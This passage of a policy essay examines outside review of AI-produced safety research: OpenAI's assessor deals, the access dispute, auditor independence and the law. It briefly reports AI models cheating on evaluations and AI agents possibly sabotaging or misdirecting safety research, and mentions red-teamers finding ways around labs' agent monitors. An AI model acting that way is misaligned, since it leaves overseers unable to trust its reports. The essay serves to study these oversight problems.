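- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It can set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledges that the scope is smaller than METR had proposed. A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, awaits agreement on its scope.
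- Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The two organisations hope to follow this with about eight weeks of work and broader access in early 2027.
- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers, and will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz considers this close to contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

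The table compares Apollo's terms with those of three METR projects.

| Project | What the reviewer could see | What the company could remove or block | Would outsiders learn of a withdrawal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR on Anthropic's pilot report, 2025 | Full report, draft internal review, written answers, one staff interview | Anthropic reviewed the text and changed nothing | Not stated |
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | The model, its raw reasoning, answers to a questionnaire | OpenAI had to approve publication | Not stated |
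| METR's Frontier Risk Report, 2026 | Top internal models, their raw reasoning, non-public information | Each company's own information, but not the report | No, a company could leave silently |
| Apollo at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Selected models, data, records and staff | Confidential information, but not a finding for being unfavourable | Probably, since Apollo may explain its limits publicly |

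### The dispute over access

Critics soon objected that the agreements fell far short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's Slack and that only two seemed free to talk to employees, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Von Arx argued that conversations with staff matter because they show reviewers what they are missing. If someone not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion.

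Tomek Korbak, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI had dismissed in October, called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, added that in many cases OpenAI can approve each member of an assessor's team. The point is still fair, because a company that can turn down individual reviewers could turn down the toughest ones.

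OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It added in a statement to NPR that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and have a process for getting official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the access is deep and covers some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

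OpenAI has reason to be cautious, because every outsider with full access gives thieves another target. In August METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public AI models and later probed its systems, although it believes they obtained nothing sensitive. This risk is a good reason to require secure rooms and company-owned computers, which Apollo has accepted, but a weaker reason for choosing which employees an assessor may question.

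In early December, Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote publicly that OpenAI was not providing the access it had promised and was limiting the assessment to one part of a model's training, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026). Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access and was trying to influence decisions while talks were ongoing. Chen said the assessors had access to the company's largest reinforcement learning run, with its transcripts and monitors, and that Apollo could request more.

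Neither man publicly identified a request that OpenAI had refused, so outsiders can't tell exactly where the limit is. If Apollo sees only that training run, it can't properly assess what models did during internal use. But Chen spoke of initial access, and the assessment has two stages, so more access may follow. Nightingale predicted in a memo that Apollo would probably have to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion. The other assessors declined to comment or did not respond to TechCrunch, although Transluce had made clear from the start that its access was not comparable to an employee's.

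The critics are right that this is not employee-like access, since employees can read Slack and talk to colleagues without waiting for approval. But unlike most employees, Apollo can tell the public what OpenAI would not show it. Meinke's complaint did more for readers than a silent exit would have, because it gave them a reason to be careful with Apollo's verdict months before it is due.

### How little of this checks AI-produced safety research

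Most outside reviewers examine a model, a company's report on its risks, or the systems that monitor its AI agents. In two separate three-week exercises in 2026, METR's staff looked for ways around the monitoring at Anthropic and, with a colleague from Redwood Research, at OpenAI. They found new vulnerabilities at both companies. These kinds of review are valuable, but they don't establish whether a particular safety finding by AI agents is correct.

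A few projects come closer to checking developers' safety research. In October 2025 METR published its recommendations on the methods of OpenAI's risk experiments with gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, along with OpenAI's response. Transluce's work may also help indirectly, because a safety study depends on the quality of its tests. But neither project is meant to read the agents' logs from a study such as Anthropic's of August 2026 and decide whether the claimed improvements are real.

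Anthropic's pilot report considered whether an AI system might sabotage safety research. METR objected that Anthropic concentrated on how a model might spoil experiments or code, and paid too little attention to how it might steer a team in the wrong direction. This was a minor issue for Opus 4, but it matters more when AI agents propose the ideas as well as test them. A reviewer could then confirm that every experiment ran correctly and still miss that the agents had avoided the most important questions.

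OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) advises evaluators to state which claim a test supports and to look for cheating, leaked answers and broken tasks. It cites METR's evaluation of GPT-5.4, in which people reviewed the model's apparent successes and excluded those that came from cheating, which lowered the estimated time horizon from about 13 hours to about 6. Reviewers could run the same checks on research by AI agents, which also sometimes cheat. But OpenAI leaves open how outsiders should evaluate claims about misalignment, the subject of much of the safety research that needs endorsing.

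Outside reviewers also have too much to read. The team that investigated the Hugging Face break-in had six days on site and so much material that it "had to heavily delegate" its analysis to AI agents, as Mother Jones reported. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. An outside reviewer asked to endorse a study with 1,601 attempts would probably also have to delegate the analysis to AI, quite possibly to one of the developer's own models.

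## Whether an outside endorser should be required

Most outside review of AI developers is voluntary, and hardly any of it covers safety research by AI agents. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from the developers' own industry body, supports outside assessment "where appropriate", which leaves the choice to the companies. A government could instead require a developer to obtain an outside endorser's verdict before relying on AI-produced safety research. The argument for this has four premises:

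1. People outside the company can't check the research themselves, so they rely on endorsers.
2. A stake in the company lowers the value of an endorsement.
3. Capable people without such a stake exist, or someone can train them.
4. The gain from an outside endorsement exceeds its cost in delay and leaks.

If all four are true, outside endorsements are worth having, but that alone doesn't justify requiring them. Developers might seek them voluntarily if customers and regulators distrusted studies without one. But nearly all studies now lack one, so readers learn little from its absence, and a developer with weak research loses nothing by not asking. Brundage and colleagues add that under a voluntary system, careful companies pay for audits while careless rivals avoid the expense.

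### Research that readers can't check

Readers don't need a compulsory endorser for everything. Retraining all 1,601 attempts from Anthropic's August study would take about 800 hours on one graphics processor, which would cost $2,400 at an assumed $3 an hour, plus the cost of scoring. A university group could do this without asking anyone's permission. Most readers would still have to trust that group, but it would be an outside endorser even without a requirement.

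The argument for requiring an outside endorser is much stronger for experiments on closed models and for the judgement that the evidence justifies a release. The requirement could therefore apply only when a developer cites the research in a release decision and outsiders can't rerun the important parts.

In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) favour a similar limit for AI products in general. They want lawmakers to decide which systems need outside evaluation based partly on how severe and reversible the possible harm is. In low-risk cases, they would accept the developer's own tests.

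### What insiders know and what outsiders want

Staff know things about their research that the write-up leaves out, such as which early results looked odd and which benchmark the team distrusts. That knowledge can make up for their conflict of interest, at least when the alternative is an outside endorser who has read only the paper.

An outside reviewer who has the logs, the models and permission to question staff can learn much of what insiders know. The objection that outsiders know too little therefore applies to review without that access. The staff may learn something too. In 2025, METR's questions led Anthropic to find that one of its own answers about training was wrong.

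Outside reviewers have interests of their own. Developers decide who gets access to their models, and researchers who probe those models risk losing access or facing legal threats, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026). Evaluators and developers' staff often belong to the same social circles and share ideas about which risks matter. Kalkar and colleagues cite a warning from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a research and advocacy group, that this overlap could produce a "monoculture". Other interests encourage harsh reviews. A damning report may bring an evaluator more attention than a reassuring one, and some reviewers would welcome a reason to slow AI development.

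These are good reasons to constrain outside reviewers, but not to rely on staff instead, who often have the same friends and beliefs and also own company shares and report to a manager. Disclosure and recusal (standing aside from a case) can deal with most financial interests. Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that there is no equally good method for political or ideological interests. They suggest that evaluators record how each finding follows from the evidence, so that people with different views can challenge it.

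### Finding enough capable reviewers

Hatheway (2026) points out in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that most researchers who could evaluate the most capable models work for the companies that build them. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people, including those at government institutes, worked full-time on outside safety evaluation of such models.

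Whether there are enough outside reviewers depends on how much research the requirement covers. Suppose 300 people are available, each works 45 weeks a year, and one review takes four people three weeks. If they spent a tenth of their time on these reviews, they could complete about 112 a year. That might cover the studies that developers cite when they release models, but it would fall far short of all the research AI agents produce.

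Training could enlarge the pool of outside reviewers, provided someone tests whether it works. Kalkar and colleagues recommend a practice from forensic laboratories, where examiners sometimes receive test cases disguised as routine work. Reviewers of AI safety research could likewise receive studies with planted errors. The share of those errors a reviewer finds would be better evidence of competence than a certificate.

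Planted errors are limited to mistakes someone has thought of, and on hard-to-supervise tasks the worst mistakes may be ones nobody would think of. An outsider may at least find it easier to report that nobody can tell whether the research is sound, since their colleagues aren't waiting to launch a product. Kalkar and colleagues would count "insufficient evidence" as a valid finding, so that a company couldn't pass by withholding information.

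If reviewers have the developer's own AI do their reading, the developer is in effect reviewing its own work. A model from another developer would be better, though the two models may make the same errors because companies use similar data and methods.

People can check some of the AI's reading themselves. If 3% of the attempts it passed as clean contain cheating, the chance that a random sample of 100 includes at least one of them is

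1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

The sample helps only if the person reading it recognises the cheating.

### The rules in *Frontier AI Auditing* and AEF-1

Shareholdings shrink the pool of reviewers further, because many experts on advanced AI own shares in a company that builds it. As a compromise, Brundage and colleagues propose in *Frontier AI Auditing* that the lead auditor be barred from directly owning shares in the company under review, while other team members could keep theirs if they disclosed them.

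AEF-1, a 2025 standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, appears to be stricter. According to Kalkar and colleagues, its guidance is that people should not evaluate a company if they or their immediate family directly own its shares.

The compromise helps little if the lead auditor owns no shares in the developer but the only person on the team who understands a training method owns $5 million of them. Brundage and colleagues recognise that a lead auditor could act as a front for a subcontractor who does the real work. They suggest making lead auditors sign their findings, which has improved results in financial auditing. They also defended the looser rule partly because former employees can't quickly sell shares in a private company, an argument that is weaker for Anthropic since its listing.

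Brundage and colleagues also want cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors in either direction, but they don't fix a length. If a long break would exclude too many experts, they would let recent employees do a narrow technical task under someone else's lead. Under California's new law on AI auditors, an audit firm may not assign anyone who had material responsibility at the company for the subject of the audit in the previous 12 months, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

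Limits on financial dependence are harder to copy from accounting, where regulators often start to worry when one client supplies 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. An evaluator whose only clients were five frontier developers would get at least 20% of its fees from one of them. It would need at least seven clients to keep each one at or below 15%. Brundage and colleagues therefore consider setting a higher limit or having evaluators also work for other kinds of clients.

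AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose financial dependence and forbids payment that depends on the result. These rules don't stop an evaluator from hoping for another contract, so Brundage and colleagues called for progress by the end of 2026 towards payment models that avoid direct dependence. They did not recommend a particular one, because there is little evidence about which would work.

Kalkar and colleagues have proposed a detailed plan for a fund into which developers would pay compulsory fees, and whose administrator would choose, assign and pay the evaluators. A company could object that an evaluator had a conflict of interest or lacked qualifications, but couldn't pick its own. The fund would pay evaluators as they completed agreed stages of work, with no bonus for finding more faults, and would keep a reserve for repeating experiments. Neither developers nor evaluators would help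 govern it. In an earlier proposal, Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*, the Frontier Model Forum would start the fund, which would give the developers' industry body an early say in how it worked.

The people who make these proposals also have a stake in them. *Frontier AI Auditing* has staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce among its co-authors, and mandatory audits would create demand for such organisations. Kalkar and her co-authors belong to evaluation organisations too. Their arguments may still be right, but readers have some reason to be wary of estimates of how quickly the field could grow.

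Even an auditor who followed all these rules might not detect deliberate deception. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. Today's best practice reaches only the lowest, at which auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and the top two levels aren't feasible yet. For now, an outside endorser can guard against bias in a sincere colleague much better than against a company that hides its logs.

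### The cost of delay and leaks

Let q be the chance that a study is unsound although staff have endorsed it, r the chance that an outsider would catch the error, H the harm from relying on the study, and C the cost of the review, including delay and the risk of leaks. The review is worthwhile on average if

q × r × H > C

Whether an outside review is worth its cost depends heavily on when it starts. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10% of endorsed studies are unsound and an outsider catches a fifth of those. One review in 50 then prevents a mistake, so the harm from a mistake must be more than 50 times the cost of a review. If reviewers work while the developer is still preparing the release, a review might cost $200,000, and the harm would have to exceed $10 million. If the review delays a launch at a cost of $50 million, the harm would have to exceed $2.5 billion.

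Outside review is hard to schedule because leading developers release models about every two months, according to Kalkar and colleagues. A three-week review that began after the research was finished would take up more than a third of that interval. If the reviewer joined when the AI agents started work, they could do most of the reading while the research was under way.

Waiting for outside endorsement can also be dangerous, because it delays the use of methods that, for example, make models less deceptive. Regulators or developers' own policies could allow a new method to be added to existing safeguards immediately, and require endorsement only before a developer drops an older safeguard or cites the method as a reason for release. This would let urgent work continue, but a new method can have harmful side effects even when the existing safeguards stay in place.

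The risk of leaks raises C, the cost of a review. A one-in-1,000 chance of a leak that cost $1 billion would add $1 million to the cost of a $200,000 review, which would then have to prevent a harm of $60 million instead of $10 million to be worthwhile. Secure rooms, background checks and a small team would reduce the risk. Kalkar and colleagues would also revoke the official status of evaluators who mishandled secrets, which would give evaluators a strong reason to be careful.

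### What the law requires now

No law covered by these sources requires an outside endorser for a particular piece of safety research. The closest legal duties apply to models and to companies' safety practices.

| Rule | Outside evaluation required |
|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | None, but large developers must disclose how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing catastrophic risks |
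| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | No independent audit |
| Illinois's SB 315, with audits from January 2028 | A yearly independent audit of a large developer's compliance |
| The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI | Independent evaluation of models by companies that sign the code, if they can find qualified evaluators |

The August 2025 version of California's SB 53 still had a section on independent audits, according to Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework Scoring Analysis* (2025). The final law does not require audits, and developers only have to report the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, as Mayer Brown (2025) explains. A developer that used no outside evaluators could comply by disclosing that.

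Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that neither California nor New York requires independent audits. California's September 2026 laws on AI auditors regulate who may do certain audits but don't require companies to commission one. SB 813 creates an official status for "independent verification organizations", and AB 1405 requires auditors who check compliance with state law to register by 2029. Governor Gavin Newsom also asked a group of experts whether the state should make the leading developers accept evaluators on their premises. The group was due to report in November, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

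The EU's code is voluntary, but following it helps a company show that it complies with the AI Act. Signatories must describe external evaluations in a report on each model, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. There is an exception for companies that can't find a qualified evaluator, and it could be a large one while so few evaluators exist. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues listed Meta and the Chinese developers among those that had not signed.

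Illinois has the strictest of these rules. An auditor must have demonstrated competence in the safety of frontier models, and its pay can't depend on the results, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The developer must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of material it has published, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer must publish a high-level summary of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it (Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*).

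However, the developer still hires the auditor, the arrangement that failed in Gujarat's pollution audits. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which may be less than the cost of delaying a launch. The auditor also checks whether the company complied with the law's rules on its safety framework, so an AI-produced training method would come up only if it mattered to that framework.

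A compliance audit can be only as demanding as the rules it checks against. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that SB 53 sets no minimum standard for what companies promise. An auditor could therefore truthfully confirm that a developer had kept a promise to do very little.

The US Congress may add a national requirement. Under the FRONTIER AI Act, a July 2026 bill, licensed outside organisations would assess the largest developers for catastrophic risks every six months. OpenAI told legislators that it could support the bill's provision on outside verification, according to Diario Libre's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind apoyan auditorías externas obligatorias para la IA* (2026). This is evidence against the idea that developers see outside review as unworkable, though a company can support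 a requirement in principle and still negotiate hard over assessors' access.

### Alternatives to an outside endorser

Internal reviewers who report to the board would be faster, could read everything, and would create less risk of leaks. But Brundage and colleagues consider such teams too dependent on the company to provide credible assurance on their own. The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 combines internal and outside review. As Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* describes it, each company should have both an internal team and an outside auditor assess its safety controls, and an independent board committee oversee both sets of reports.

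Releasing all the code, data and logs would let anyone repeat the work, so readers wouldn't depend on one appointed reviewer. This is the best option for research on open models. It works badly for closed models, whose designs are trade secrets, and for collections of harmful prompts. Publication also doesn't guarantee that anyone will check the work. A developer could release the records of 1,601 attempts and receive no objections, either because the work was sound or because nobody had read them. Paying someone to rerun a sample would show which explanation was right.

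Competitors have the expertise and computing power that many outside reviewers lack. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models and published the findings that August. Anthropic reported that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped with simulated misuse more readily than its own models did, but that OpenAI's o3 generally behaved as well as Claude or better. OpenAI found that Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy. Anthropic's praise for o3 is some evidence that a rival can be fair.

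A competitor may still exaggerate faults to win customers. It may also be lenient, because its own models will be reviewed next and both companies want the public to trust AI, and these biases need not cancel out. Access is a greater problem. The exchange used models that were already on sale, but checking the best result in Anthropic's August study would have required an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8 and details of its training. Few developers would show those to a rival. Competitor review is therefore better suited to testing released models than to endorsing the research behind the next one.

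### One training method under a stricter rule

Suppose a developer's AI agents try 150 training methods to make models less deceptive. The best method closes 60% of the gap to a perfect score, averaged over 40 comparisons, some of them on an unreleased model. The developer wants to use the method on its next model in place of an older, slower procedure, and to cite it as a reason to think that model is safe.

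Under the rule, a third party appoints the reviewer, the reviewer's verdict becomes public even if the reviewer refuses to endorse the work, and someone reruns a sample of the experiments. The developer would notify the fund's administrator when the agents began work and pay a fixed fee. The administrator would draw a review team at random from a list of qualified people, excluding anyone who owned the developer's shares or had recently worked there.

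Random appointment stops the developer from choosing lenient reviewers. It also removes most of the reviewers' financial reason to please the developer, which can't award them the next contract. The reviewers didn't produce the research, so they have no work to defend. But they may still have friends at the developer, hope to work there one day or share its assumptions about AI. If the list of reviewers is short, they may also expect to meet the same staff again soon.

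The team then gets the full logs and supervised access to the unreleased model. Before seeing any results, it writes down what it will test and what would count as failure, so it can't adjust its standards to suit the outcome. If the developer refuses to provide something, an arbitrator decides whether it must, but the arbitrator can't rule on a file that nobody outside the company knows about.

For the rerun, the team picks ten of the 40 comparisons at random after the developer has submitted its results, so staff can't prepare those ten with special care. If eight of the 40 results would fail a rerun, the sample has about a 92% chance of including at least one of them, but the chance falls to 44% if only two would fail. A rerun of this size is likely to expose widespread error or wishful reporting but can easily miss an isolated mistake, so the team should also rerun any result on which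 the release depends.

Suppose the method closes 45% of the gap in the rerun instead of 60%. This could happen without any cheating, because the best of 150 noisy scores tends to be too high. The rerun corrects for that luck and for the staff's readiness to believe a flattering number. But it can't correct for a benchmark that measures the wrong thing, such as whether a model avoids obvious lies, even if it measures that reliably.

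The team might conclude that the experiments ran as described, that the improvement is real but smaller than the developer reported, and that it carries over to the unreleased model. The team might also refuse to endorse the plan to drop the older procedure, because it can't tell whether the new method prevents subtler deception. These conclusions would be public, with secret details removed. The developer could ask for a second team, but the administrator would appoint it and publish both verdicts, so the developer couldn't keep asking until a team agreed and show readers only that verdict.

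Publication also puts pressure on reviewers, because a refusal that might delay a well-known product will attract reporters and lawyers. A cautious reviewer may prefer to endorse the work "with reservations", which would be harder if each claim needed a separate verdict. The administrator could also have a different team check a few reviews without warning and give fewer assignments to reviewers who had missed obvious problems. That would discourage carelessness and favouritism, but reviewers who shared a blind spot would keep confirming each other's mistakes.

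After this verdict, the developer could use the new method alongside the older procedure but couldn't cite it as a reason to drop that procedure. The developer's executives, who have shares and a launch date, would still decide whether to release the model. They could also avoid the rule by using the method without citing it and claiming that other evidence justified the release. To prevent that, the rule would have to cover every major change to a model's safety training, which would give the same few hundred experts many more reviews to do.
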